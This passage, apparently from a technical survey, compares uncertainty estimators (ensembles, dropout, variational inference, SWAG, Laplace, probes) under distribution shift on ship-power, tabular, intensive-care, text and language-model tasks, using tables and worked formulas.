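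On the real data, the four ensembles differ mostly in accuracy. Their ratios to random order lie between 0.71 and 0.73, so the symbolic ensemble ranked its errors almost as well as the others and came last because its errors were larger. Under random conditions, the symbolic ensemble had the smallest errors, but the plain ensemble had the best R-AUC because its uncertainty estimates identified its worst predictions.

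#### Agreement between simulation and reality

The ranking of the eight estimators on simulated voyages agrees well with their ranking on all real records (Kendall's tau 0.79). Much of this agreement comes from the two symbolic models, which rank last on both. Among the other six, tau is 0.60, and it drops to 0.20 when the comparison uses only the shifted real records. Neither value is statistically significant with six estimators. The simulation could identify an unsuitable model, but it was little help in choosing among the rest for shifted conditions, which matter most.

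For the ensemble of plain networks, the root mean squared error was 2% higher on shifted records than on familiar ones in the simulation, and 53% higher in the real data. The recorded inputs changed in the same way in both cases. The simulation assumes that these inputs determine the power completely, apart from the added noise, so the much larger increase in the real data probably comes from influences that nobody recorded. The added noise may also hide some of the increase in the simulation.

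#### Comparison with the order on images

Ovadia and colleagues also tested four of these estimators on images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, ensembles had the best median Brier score, followed by dropout, variational inference and the plain network. The four rank in the same order by R-AUC on the shifted ship records, but dropout and variational inference swap places when all real records are pooled.

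This is the closest match so far between artificial shift in images and natural shift in a table, but it is weak statistical evidence. Four estimators would fall into a given order by chance one time in 24, and dropout and variational inference are practically tied on the shifted records. The two rankings also use different scores.

Variational inference did much better here than on the advertising table of Ovadia and colleagues, where it trained badly. A single variational network nearly matched an ensemble of ten ordinary networks on all real records. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 50 and 20 units. Ovadia and colleagues also got their best results with variational inference on a simple task, the MNIST digits. The method's rank may depend more on network size than on whether the data are images or tables.

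Researchers still use these data. *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025) tests robustness on the weather and ship tasks. Because access to the official ship test set is restricted, it uses the shifted development set, which has winds of only 19 to 26 knots, so its results are not directly comparable with those in the table.

### Estimators missing from the comparison

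The main 2021 results compare single models with ensembles of the same models. Malinin and colleagues chose ensembles because they improve both accuracy and uncertainty estimates, work for almost any task, and need no information about the shift. They left other approaches to later work, so their results can show whether averaging several copies of a model helps, but not whether ensembles are better than the Laplace approximation, SWAG or conformal prediction.

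The ensembles also differ by task, with ten boosted models for weather, three transformers for translation and five networks for driving. A weak gain in translation could be due to the text, the small ensemble or the score. None of the main comparisons gives a single model as much computation as the ensemble.

Recalibration is missing because multiplying every predicted variance by the same constant cannot change R-AUC. A company that needs intervals with 90% coverage would learn little from these scores about which estimator to use.

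The additional experiments allow a limited comparison of a plain network, dropout and a deep ensemble across tasks. They cover temperature, precipitation, the two driving models and ship power, with three pairs of estimators for each, or 15 in total. By R-AUC on the pooled data, 12 of the 15 pairs have the same order as on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. All three exceptions come from driving, where dropout beat the ensemble with both models and a single DIM network beat an ensemble of five. The 15 pairs are not independent, because the two weather tasks share their inputs.

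Malinin and colleagues warn that a model may do well on a fixed test set by luck, and they place more trust in findings that recur across tasks. They also note that the benchmark does not test decisions. A ship's route planner, for example, would need a rule for weighing an uncertain power estimate against a longer route, and they know of no agreed way to design or judge such a rule.

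## Tables from other regions, hospitals and populations

Most tables in banks, hospitals and public offices describe people, and a model trained on some people often has to make predictions about others, such as patients of another hospital or voters in another region. To test this, researchers hold out all the rows from one group, train the model on the rest and measure how well it predicts for the held-out group.

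### TableShift

Gardner and colleagues collected 15 such tests in TableShift, a public benchmark of yes-or-no predictions from real records. The table shows ten of them and how much accuracy a carefully tuned boosted-tree model lost on each held-out group.

| Prediction | Rows split by | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil answers the next question correctly | school | 34.5 |
| Customer repays a home-equity loan (HELOC) | outside credit rating | 22.6 |
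| Person on a low income has public health insurance | disability status | 14.5 |
| Intensive-care patient dies in hospital | type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | source of admission | 5.9 |
| Child has a raised level of lead in the blood | household poverty | 5.1 |
| Person has diabetes | race | 4.5 |
| Person voted in a presidential election | region | 2.6 |
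| Household received food stamps | region | 2.4 |
| Worker earns at least $56,000 | region | 1.3 |

The voting task trains on every American region except the South, and the loan task trains on applicants with an outside credit rating above 63 and tests on the rest. Some of these splits resemble real use. A company that sells teaching software will encounter new schools, and a lender has repayment records mainly for the customers it accepted. The intensive-care task excludes patients on Medicare or Medicaid, the two large public insurance programmes, from training, which a hospital building a mortality model seems unlikely to do. Gardner and colleagues also kept only tasks on which tuned models lost a significant amount of accuracy, so the benchmark can't show how often a new population reduces accuracy.

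TableShift compared 19 methods: boosted trees, neural networks (some of them designed for tables), and training methods meant to make a network robust to a change of group or of label frequencies. It measured whether the predicted labels were right and did not compare uncertainty estimators, so its results contain no ranking of estimators to compare with the one from images.

Accuracy on familiar rows and accuracy on the held-out group correlated at 0.81 across all models and tasks, partly because some tasks are easier than others. No method consistently beat the boosted trees. The robust training methods narrowed the gap between the two accuracies mainly by doing worse on familiar rows.

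Label shift, the change in label frequencies, had a correlation of about 0.7 with the loss of accuracy, while covariate shift and concept shift had no clear relation to it. The four tasks with the largest label shift were also the only four that lost more than 10 points. Training methods designed for label shift did not remove the loss, and they often lowered accuracy on both sets of rows.

Some of this link may be arithmetic. On the blood-lead task, Kim and colleagues found that logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees all had a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two labels, so these models almost certainly predicted "not raised" for every child. The accuracy of such a model equals the share of children without raised levels, so it falls by as much as that share does. The models' other scores imply that about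 8% of the held-out children had raised levels. If the tuned model of Gardner and colleagues also predicted "not raised" for every child, the rate among the better-off children was about 3%. A model that gave every child a 3% chance of raised levels would then be 5 points overconfident on the poorer, held-out children.

### Estimators on intensive-care records

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) compared uncertainty estimators on held-out groups of patients. It used intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, with 21,139 stays at one Boston hospital, and eICU, with 38,072 stays at many American hospitals. The models predicted from the first 48 hours of a stay whether the patient would die in hospital, as about 13% did in both datasets. Their inputs were 588 summaries of 14 measurements, such as the average heart rate in the last quarter of the period.

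Ulmer and colleagues tested logistic regression, a plain network with and without temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and three ensembles. The first was an ordinary deep ensemble. In the second, each member trained on a different sample of the patients. In the third, called an anchored ensemble, training pulls each member's weights towards a different random point, which keeps the members diverse. They also tested two models that don't use the outcome and only measure how unusual a record is. One is a form of principal component analysis, and the other is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a record and then restore it.

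The score was AUROC for telling shifted patients from familiar ones, so it measures detection, not calibration or the ranking of errors.

#### Artificially altered features

In the artificial test, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen input by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this with a hundred different inputs. With a good estimator, the corrupted records should become easier to detect as the factor grows. For most of the networks, AUROC instead fell well below chance because they assigned lower uncertainty to the corrupted records than to the intact ones.

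Far from the training data, a network tends to continue whatever trend it has learned. If an input adds 0.1 to the logarithm of the odds of death, multiplying that input by 1,000 raises its contribution to 100, and the predicted risk becomes practically 1. Several networks that learned the same trend will all agree on this prediction. Only the anchored ensemble, variational inference and the two models of unusual records avoided the problem. Variational inference's answers probably varied because it underfit the data, as Ulmer and colleagues suspect. It predicted mortality poorly even on familiar patients.

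#### Real groups of patients

For the more realistic tests, they removed groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity, diagnosis or type of admission from training, then tested on them. They also trained on one collection and tested on the other. The table gives results for models trained on the Boston data and omits variational inference. On Boston patients like those in training, these models predicted death with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.85.

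| Shifted patients | Inputs that differ significantly | AUROC for predicting death | Higher uncertainty than familiar patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 70% | 0.34 to 0.47 | yes |
| Elective admissions | 64% | 0.86 to 0.88 | no |
| Emergency and urgent admissions | 59% | 0.71 to 0.75 | hardly |
| Thyroid disorders | 39% | 0.81 | no |
| Patients in eICU | nearly all records separate | 0.86 to 0.88 | only with some estimators |

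Newborns were the only group the estimators detected. The warning would have been valuable, because the models did worse than guessing on newborns, but few hospitals would apply a model trained on adults to them. Emergency patients are more worrying, because a model trained only on elective patients was clearly worse at ranking them by risk but hardly more uncertain about them.

A detection score counts low uncertainty on unfamiliar patients as a failure, even when the model predicts well for them. The networks predicted deaths better among elective patients than among familiar patients, so low uncertainty may have been appropriate. The models also ranked risks well for the eICU patients, whose records looked quite different. A hospital that discarded every prediction for unfamiliar-looking patients would have lost good predictions.

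The ranking of methods on artificially altered inputs only partly matches their ranking on natural shifts. The two models of unusual records did best on altered inputs and also when trained on one hospital collection and tested on the other, in both directions. The anchored ensemble and variational inference also did well on altered inputs, but they detected the change of collection only when trained on the Boston data and tested on eICU. No method detected the patient groups other than newborns, so there is no ranking to compare for those groups, and the anchored ensemble's good results on altered inputs did not carry over to them.

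Ulmer and colleagues criticise citing the image results of Ovadia and colleagues as evidence that these estimators are safe under shift. Their own results do not overturn the image ranking, since a model can stay well calibrated on patients it fails to flag as new. But they show that the ranking does not support the common assumption that the estimator best calibrated on blurred images will also flag unfamiliar patients.

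### AdapTable

Kim and colleagues found tabular networks that were overconfident on some data and underconfident on others, so a correction in one fixed direction will not do. Their method, AdapTable, gives each row its own temperature and then corrects the label frequencies. It needs no labels from the new population and leaves the original model unchanged. For each batch of 64 new rows, it does the following:

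1. It subtracts the training average of each column from the new values, which shows how the batch has moved.
2. A small additional network combines these differences across columns, so that it can detect columns that shift together. From the result and the model's output for a row, it computes a first temperature for that row.
3. AdapTable rescales the probabilities with these temperatures and ranks the rows by the gap between the two most probable labels. A small gap means high uncertainty.
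4. It then returns to the original outputs and assigns a final temperature T to the most uncertain quarter of the rows, 1/T to the most certain quarter, and 1 to the rest.
5. To estimate the new label frequencies, it divides each row's original probabilities by the training frequencies, makes them add up to one again and averages them over the batch. A running estimate from earlier batches enters with a weight of 10%.
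6. It applies the label-shift formula to the probabilities from step 4 and averages the result with those probabilities.

The temperature depends on ρ, the frequency of the commonest training label divided by that of the rarest:

T = 1.5ρ / (ρ − 1)

T is 1.69 when there are nine healthy patients for each ill one (ρ = 9), but 9 when the labels are nearly balanced (ρ = 1.2). A T of 9 would change a confidence of 0.80 to 0.54 in the uncertain quarter and to almost 1 in the certain quarter. Such probabilities may help the method choose better labels, but a doctor should check them against outcomes before reading them as risks.

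Step 5 is also biased towards equal label frequencies. Suppose 90% of the training rows have one label and an uninformative model gives every row probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing by the training frequencies gives 0.5 and 0.5, even if nothing has shifted. AdapTable therefore somewhat favours rare labels, whether or not their frequency has changed.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on six TableShift tasks. The main scores are balanced accuracy and macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two labels. Both give a rare label as much weight as a common one. They are computed on predictions after both calibration and label correction, so they don't measure calibration alone. The table gives macro F1 in percent on the held-out groups.

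| Task | Network | Network with AdapTable | CatBoost | CatBoost with AdapTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | 38.2 | 64.5 | 51.7 | 65.4 |
| Voting | 77.3 | 78.6 | 76.8 | 78.6 |
| Return to hospital | 60.2 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 58.1 | 65.4 | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| Lead in the blood | 47.9 | 60.9 | 47.9 | 61.7 |
| Diabetes | 55.5 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 62.5 |

The paper reports two different gains on home-equity loans as its headline improvement: 26 points in this experiment and 16 in the experiment with ideal confidences. Macro F1 rose on all six tasks for both models. Balanced accuracy also rose, except for CatBoost on voting, where it fell from 80.4% to 79.6%.

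The largest gains came on loans, lead and diabetes. On lead, both original models had predicted the same label for every child, so almost any push towards the rare label would have improved these scores. A comparison with simply changing the decision threshold would show how much the estimate of the new frequencies contributes.

Kim and colleagues did isolate the calibration step in one experiment, by replacing it with two standard methods, isotonic regression and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the model's output. On the loan data, Platt scaling reached 61.6, so most of the gain did not depend on their calibrator. On the voting data, it scored 73.3, below the unmodified network's 77.3. Plots of confidence against accuracy for the loan data show less overconfidence and underconfidence after calibration. The average temperature rose as the test rows moved further from the training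 data.

TENT, which updates a network to make it more confident on new data, had worked well on corrupted images but did not help on any task in the study. On loans it lowered macro F1 from 38.2 to 33.2. Kim and colleagues attribute this to rows with different labels mixing inside a tabular network, whereas images with different labels form separate clusters. Sharpening the existing predictions then reinforces the wrong ones as well.

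### BatchEnsemble on tables and time series

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* directly compares the calibration of a single network, dropout, a deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble on five tables and two time series. Both ensembles have ten members. The shifts on the tables are artificial. The researchers picked the two most influential numerical columns and moved every row with a value in the lowest or highest 2.5% of either column from the training set to the test set. By their formula, about half of the test rows are then extreme. Unusually large houses or old customers could appear in practice, but a user would be unlikely to remove all of them from the training data first.

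On the California housing table, the typical error of both ensembles rose from about 0.10 to 0.18 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while the error of dropout and the single network rose to 0.54. The deep ensemble also had the best negative log-likelihood, closely followed by BatchEnsemble. This ranking matches the one on corrupted images.

The single network nevertheless had the best interval coverage, with and without the shift. On the unshifted data, all four methods overestimated uncertainty, and averaging made this worse for the other three, as expected when the single model is already underconfident.

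Under the shift, the deep ensemble's average predicted variance was 0.417, about 13 times its mean squared error. The ratio was about three for BatchEnsemble and only about one seventh for the single network. A few extreme rows probably dominate these averages, whereas coverage counts every row equally. The single network could therefore suit a user who wants intervals that hold for most houses, but not one who cares about rare large errors.

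The methods ranked differently across the classification tables. On the Adult table, where the task is to predict income, BatchEnsemble had the best score on every measure of uncertainty, followed by the deep ensemble and dropout. On a table of breast tumours, all four methods had the same expected calibration error (ECE). On a table of spoken vowels, both kinds of ensemble came first.

The time series are monthly American electricity production and daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne. The networks trained on the first 80% of each series and forecast the rest. Any shift in these data is natural, but the study does not measure its size. BatchEnsemble had the best negative log-likelihood on both series, while the deep ensemble had the best calibration on temperature. The single network made larger temperature errors where its predicted uncertainty was lower.

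BatchEnsemble keeps up with deep ensembles on tables, whereas its members hardly disagreed on images. The researchers suggest that sharing weights restricts convolutional networks more than the simple networks used for tables. They concede that this does not explain why BatchEnsemble also did badly with a simple network on handwritten digits. Its rank changed with the type of data and network, even though the experimenters created the shift themselves in both cases. TabM, a popular network for tables, uses a similar kind of weight sharing, but its developers tested only its predictions and speed.

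### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN and TabICL are the best-known tabular foundation models. Their developers train them once, on millions of artificial tables. An analyst then gives the model a labelled table and new rows, and it predicts the missing labels in one pass, without further training. In effect, it approximates a Bayesian average over all the processes that could have produced the table. But in each artificial table, the labelled and unlabelled rows come from the same process. Training therefore doesn't cover the case where the new rows come from another hospital, and the model's probabilities are not guaranteed to be reliable there.

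Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine such models on three TableShift tasks. AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 on the held-out groups. The largest losses came on the blood-lead task, whereas the boosted trees of Gardner and colleagues had lost over four times as much accuracy on home-equity loans as on blood lead. This difference would make sense if label shift caused much of the accuracy loss on loans. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks people with different outcomes, so a pure label shift leaves it unchanged even though the predicted probabilities become wrong. The result is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Loza and colleagues that label shift matters most. However, the loan task has only 278 familiar test rows, so its AUROC on them should have a standard error of about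 0.03, which is as large as many of the reported losses.

An average can also hide worse results for some groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) moved TabPFN between three regions coded AZ, MA and MI. Its mean score fell only from 79.6 to 78.2, but its score for the worst-served group fell from 66.8 to 64.2. Neither study reports calibration.

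In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), TabPFN had the best average rank by both negative log-likelihood and ECE, while models made of decision trees ranked poorly. Temperature scaling lowered the other methods' ECE only to the level TabPFN reached without it. However, the inputs were numerical summaries of images and texts, and the study did not test a change of hospital, region or population.

#### An alarm for whole batches

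Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, propose a warning system for these models, called CALD. It judges a whole batch of new rows, using a second set of labelled rows from the familiar population as an anchor:

1. Record the model's own predictions for the new batch.
2. Briefly retrain the last part of the model with two aims, to predict the anchor labels correctly and to contradict its own predictions on the batch.
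3. Measure the remaining error on the anchor rows.
4. Compare it with the errors from the same procedure on batches known to be familiar, and raise an alarm if it is unusually low.

If the new rows resemble the anchor rows, the two aims conflict and the anchor error stays high. If the new rows differ, the model can change its predictions for them with little effect on the anchor error. With 99 familiar batches and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the true rate is at most 6% if the settings are fixed in advance.

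Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other warning signals on 14 data sets, some of them derived from images. CALD matched or beat the others on shifts that reduced accuracy, and gave fewer false alarms on harmless ones. But for the main comparison they chose a learning rate using known shifted data, so the guarantee on false alarms does not cover those results. The theorem behind the method applies only to very large shifts, and its condition failed on all ten data sets they checked. CALD also cannot detect a pure concept shift without labels from the new population.

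Every shift that harmed the ordinary TabPFN also harmed a version trained on artificial tables that change over time. The adapted version did measurably worse than the ordinary one on three data sets.

### Comparison with the order on images

The studies differ in what they score, which limits the comparison.

| Study | Held-out data | Score | Uncertainty estimators compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | groups of people or institutions | accuracy | none |
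| Ulmer and colleagues | groups of patients, another collection, altered inputs | detection of shifted patients | eight models and two measures of unusual records |
| Kim and colleagues | groups of people | balanced accuracy, macro F1 | three calibration methods |
| *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* | extreme rows, later dates | likelihood, calibration, ranking of errors | single network, dropout, two ensembles |
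| Loza and colleagues | groups of people | AUROC | none |
| Nguyen and colleagues | several kinds of shift | alarms for whole batches | 16 warning signals |

Ensembles had the best Brier score on corrupted photographs, the best R-AUC on the weather table with its natural shift, and the best negative log-likelihood on the California table. All three scores reward accuracy as well as good uncertainty estimates. The single network had the best interval coverage on the California table. Variational inference detected altered inputs in the intensive-care records better than the ordinary ensemble did. This reverses their order on the photographs, but detection measures something different from the Brier score used there.

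None of the studies in the table measures the calibration of several estimators on people from a new region, hospital or population. Boosted trees are the most obvious gap, because they remain the standard choice for tables and no method in TableShift consistently beat them. The work described here also reports no calibration score for TabM or the tabular foundation models on these splits, and it does not cover the Laplace approximation, SWAG or conformal prediction at all.

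A useful experiment on public data would run a single network, dropout, a deep ensemble, boosted trees and TabPFN on all 15 TableShift tasks, and report each one's signed calibration error and R-AUC before and after correcting the label frequencies. The school and loan tasks would be especially informative. If label shift causes most of the miscalibration there, the correction should improve every estimator by more than the estimators differ from one another.

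## Text from new users, groups and subjects

Seligmann and colleagues tested the same Bayesian methods on artificially corrupted photographs and on data from WILDS, where the shifts come from real applications. Two of their WILDS tasks use text. These texts have valid labels, unlike the shifted messages in the newsgroup test of Ovadia and colleagues, which fit none of the available labels. The two tasks therefore allow a direct check of whether a calibration ranking from images also holds for text.

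### The Bayesian methods on images

The comparison covers 15 estimators. Six are single models: a plain network, dropout, SWAG, the last-layer Laplace approximation, Bayes By Backprop and iVON. Six more are ensembles of these. The other three are rank-1 variational inference, SVGD and SNGP, which replaces a network's last layer with a Gaussian process.

On CIFAR-10-C, at the harshest corruption level, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.217 for the plain network, 0.141 for dropout, 0.075 for the deep ensemble and 0.018 for SWAG. SWAG did best partly because it was underconfident on clean photographs, where its accuracy was 92% and its average confidence was 88%. Corruption lowered its accuracy to 70% and its confidence to 71%, so the two nearly matched. Dropout was the best calibrated on clean photographs, with an ECE of 0.008.

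On natural shifts in images, ensembles led clearly:

| Task | New in the test data | Accuracy, plain network and ensemble | ECE, plain network and ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in camera-trap photographs | camera locations | 70.8% and 75.2% | 0.140 and 0.019 |
| Land use in satellite images, worst region | years | 31.0% and 34.2% | 0.526 and 0.271 |
| Genetic treatment of cells | laboratory batches | 8.3% and 12.2% | 0.262 and 0.071 |

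The members of these ensembles all started from the same pretrained network, with only the last layer initialised differently. An ensemble can therefore still be useful when its members share a starting point, although this limits how much they can differ.

Seligmann and colleagues also tested two small tabular datasets, where the advantage was smaller. On house prices without a shift, the ensemble cut the mean squared error from 10.7 to 6.0, but its intervals were too wide, and its calibration error was 0.099, against 0.036 for the plain network. When the researchers left part of the data out of training to create a gap, the calibration errors were 0.054 for the ensemble and 0.040 for the plain network. The ensemble of well-calibrated models was underconfident, as the theory of averaging predicts.

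### Toxic comments and product reviews

The first text task, CivilComments, is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. The comments are grouped by the demographic groups they mention, such as Muslims or LGBTQ people, and the main score is the accuracy on the group for which the model is least accurate. The second task, Amazon, is to predict the star rating, from one to five, of product reviews by people who do not appear in the training data. Its main score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, meaning the model does worse for only a tenth of the reviewers.

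Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, for both tasks. A negative signed calibration error in the table means the model is overconfident. The accuracy for reviews is the average over all new reviewers.

| Estimator | Signed error, harshly corrupted CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, worst comment group | Signed error, worst comment group | Accuracy, new reviewers | Signed error, new reviewers |
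|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | −0.217 | 42.0% | −0.353 | 65.5% | −0.067 |
| Deep ensemble | −0.075 | 41.9% | −0.349 | 65.9% | −0.058 |
| Dropout | −0.141 | 32.6% | −0.417 | 65.7% | −0.019 |
| SWAG | −0.012 | 44.8% | −0.184 | 63.9% | +0.031 |
| Last-layer Laplace | −0.203 | 42.4% | −0.347 | 65.4% | −0.067 |
| Variational inference | −0.268 | 53.7% | −0.361 | 69.5% | −0.154 |
| Ensemble with variational inference | −0.114 | 52.5% | −0.338 | 70.9% | −0.105 |

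The deep ensemble removed about two thirds of the plain network's calibration error on corrupted photographs, but almost none on the worst comment group. Its negative log-likelihood was 3% lower than the plain network's on that group and 2% lower on the reviews, compared with 29% lower on the camera-trap photographs. Averaging is still guaranteed not to worsen this score, but the ensemble's members disagreed too little for it to help much. An ensemble also barely improved the ranking of errors in the Shifts translation task.

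Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned members ended up near the same solution. They doubt short training was the cause, because the comment models received 84,000 updates and the camera-trap models 97,000. They consider the task and the transformer architecture more likely causes, since the image ensembles also started from a single pretrained network. They did not test these two explanations separately, which would require fine-tuning a transformer on images or another kind of network on the comments.

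Last-layer variational inference was the most accurate method on both tasks. For the reviewer at the 10% quantile, it raised accuracy from 45.3% to 52.7%. To find out why, Seligmann and colleagues reduced the penalty on large weights in the plain network and tried last-layer versions of dropout and SWAG, but neither change matched the accuracy of variational inference. Calibration did not improve with accuracy, and on the reviews, variational inference was more than twice as overconfident as the plain network.

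The ranking of estimators on the reviews depended heavily on the score used. The ensemble with variational inference had the best negative log-likelihood of all 15 estimators, 0.748, but ranked 13th by ECE. It would suit a company that wants good probabilities overall and can recalibrate them, but not one that has to use raw confidences. SWAG's ECE was less than half that of the plain network, but its negative log-likelihood was worse, at 0.840 against 0.815.

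#### Good average calibration and a badly served group

Over all comments, the plain network had an accuracy of 91.6% and an ECE of only 0.012. On the worst group, its accuracy was 42% and its average confidence was 77%, a gap that does not show up in the overall ECE. Accuracy below 50% on a yes-or-no task suggests that one label is much more common in this group than in the rest of the data.

SWAG was better calibrated on the worst group because it was less confident everywhere. Its average confidence was 63% on that group and 73% on all comments, although it classified 88% of all comments correctly. Dropout had the best overall calibration in the main comparison but the second-worst on the group. None of these methods appears to have detected that the group was difficult. SWAG's lower confidence reduced its calibration error on the group but increased it on the other comments, so a site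 could not use that confidence to treat all comments fairly.

### Agreement between the orders

Seligmann and colleagues do not publish rank correlations between tasks, so the Kendall's tau values below are new calculations from the ECE of all 15 estimators in their appendix. They use the most severe corruption level of CIFAR-10-C and, for tasks with groups or regions, the worst group or region.

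| | Camera traps | Satellite images | Comments | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Camera traps | | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Satellite images | | | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Comments | | | | −0.18 |

With 15 estimators, tau must reach about 0.39 to be significant at the 5% level. Only the rankings on the two natural image tasks agree that well. The ranking on corrupted photographs is almost unrelated to the ranking on comments and only weakly related to the ranking on reviews. At the middle corruption level, tau is −0.10 with comments and 0.10 with reviews.

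The estimators also rank differently on the two text tasks, so the results do not support a separate ranking for text. SWAG does well on both, but dropout and its ensemble are the best calibrated on reviews and among the worst on the worst comment group. Variational inference does badly on reviews and about average on comments.

These figures somewhat understate the true agreement. Seven of the estimators have an ECE between 0.338 and 0.373 on the comments, and the 95% confidence intervals for several of them are wider than that range, so their order is partly random. The CIFAR-10 models also had 20 layers and no pretraining, and variational inference covered all their weights, while in DistilBERT it covered only the last layer. A change of rank may therefore come from the network or the version of the method instead of the data. But a user who picks an estimator for a language model from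 an image benchmark makes the same changes.

Results on familiar reviewers were a much better guide to results on new ones. The rankings of the 15 estimators by ECE on the two groups have a tau of 0.70. The shift was mild. It lowered the plain network's accuracy from 67.8% to 65.5% and moved most signed errors by about −0.02. Estimators that were already overconfident became slightly worse, while SWAG, which was underconfident, improved. Every pair of estimators that changed order included SWAG or its ensemble.

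On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the ranking of methods on clean photographs has little correlation with their ranking under the harshest corruption (tau = −0.11). Calibration on familiar data can predict how methods rank after a small shift in the same task, but it can fail to do so after a large one, when the methods' confidence falls at different rates.

### Two versions of the Laplace approximation

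The Laplace approximation hardly changed the plain network's calibration in the table above. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, report a better result on the same two text collections. They added a last-layer Laplace approximation to ready-made WILDS models and compared it with the plain network, temperature scaling and a deep ensemble. Across five WILDS tasks, the Laplace version was much better calibrated than the plain network and about as good as the other two methods, especially on shifted data.

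For a yes-or-no task, a common formula shows what the approximation does to a prediction. If the network's output on the log-odds scale is m and the approximation assigns it a variance of s², the probability becomes

p = σ( m / √(1 + πs²/8) )

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. An output of 2 normally means a probability of 0.88. With a variance of 4, the divisor is 1.60 and the probability drops to 0.78. The method thus acts like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each case, which rises where the training data say little about the last layer's weights. Like temperature scaling, it would not change the plain network's wrong labels on the worst comment group, only lower its confidence in them.

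The two studies implemented the method differently. Daxberger and colleagues chose the width of the prior that gave the best likelihood on held-out familiar data, and averaged 10,000 samples of the network's output. Seligmann and colleagues drew ten samples of the weights for each prediction, and on the comments they ignored all correlations between weights. The results on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs differ in the same way. In *Laplace Redux*, a version with an unrestricted covariance matrix was the most robust method, ahead of ensembles, whereas Seligmann and colleagues' version hardly improved on the plain network.

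The ensembles also differ. Daxberger and colleagues combined models that other researchers had trained with different methods, some designed to cope with shift. The predictions of these models probably differ more than those from repeated runs of one training method, which could explain why their ensembles compete well on text while those of Seligmann and colleagues do not. Neither "Laplace" nor "deep ensemble" ranks consistently on these two collections.

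### Estimators for generated answers

A classifier assigns a probability to each of a few labels, but a language model that writes its answer can express the same fact in many ways, and users want to know whether the fact is right. Four kinds of estimator are common.

**Token probability.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each one given the text so far. The product of these values is the probability of the whole answer, called the maximum sequence probability. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.65. This score needs no extra model runs, but long answers get low values even when every token is likely. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. Both scores also indicate more uncertainty when the model splits probability between two wordings of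 the same fact.

**Agreement among sampled answers.** Semantic entropy avoids the problem of wording. The model answers the same question several times, a second model groups the answers by meaning, and the entropy of the group frequencies is the uncertainty:

SE = − Σ_c p(c) · log p(c)

If eight of ten answers mean "Paris" and two mean "Lyon", the semantic entropy is 0.50. If all ten mean "Paris", it is zero, even if the right answer is Lyon. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) criticises such methods for needing a lot of computation and an additional model to compare meanings.

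**Stated confidence** is the model's reply when the user asks how sure it is of an answer. Getting it requires no access to probabilities or internal values, but the reply is also generated text and can be wrong for the same reasons as the answer.

**Trained probes.** A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal values whether its answer is right. The usual procedure is as follows:

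1. Let the language model answer questions with known answers, and mark each reply as right or wrong.
2. Record the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a layer of the network computes for each token.
3. Average the hidden states over the answer, or take those of a single token.
4. Train the probe to predict the marks from these numbers.
5. Apply it to new answers, which then need only one run of the language model.

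One variant needs no marked answers. In a study of clinical summaries, *Reverse Probing* (2026) asked a language model to explain each sentence ten times, computed the semantic entropy of the explanations, and trained a linear probe to predict that entropy from the hidden states. Once trained, the probe doesn't need the explanations.

The other three kinds of estimator have no training set of their own. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that probes need labelled data and are not guaranteed to work outside that data.

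### Trained probes on familiar data

Probes appear to work very well on familiar data. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), they separated true from false answers with an AUROC of at least 0.997 on one collection of questions and 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, the hardest of the four collections tested. Two methods based on sampled answers were near chance, though the paper limits this result to its own test procedure. A probe with an extra layer was never more than 0.01 better than a linear one.

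Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, explain why simple probes are enough to detect hallucinations. In a controlled test with paired examples, almost all of the usable signal was the difference between the average hidden state of hallucinated answers and that of correct ones. When Lee and colleagues removed the direction of this difference, detection fell to chance. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat 12 more complex designs.

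The same geometry could make a probe fail on other data. Suppose the hidden states of right and wrong answers form two round Gaussian clouds, and a probe that measures position along the line between their centres has an AUROC of 0.95. On a new subject, the clouds are equally far apart, but the line between their centres points in another direction. If the two directions differ by 60 degrees, the old probe's AUROC drops to 0.79. At 90 degrees it is 0.50, and at 120 degrees it is 0.21, so the probe would usually rank wrong answers above right ones. A new probe trained on the new subject would still reach 0.95.

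### Probes on other data sets and tasks

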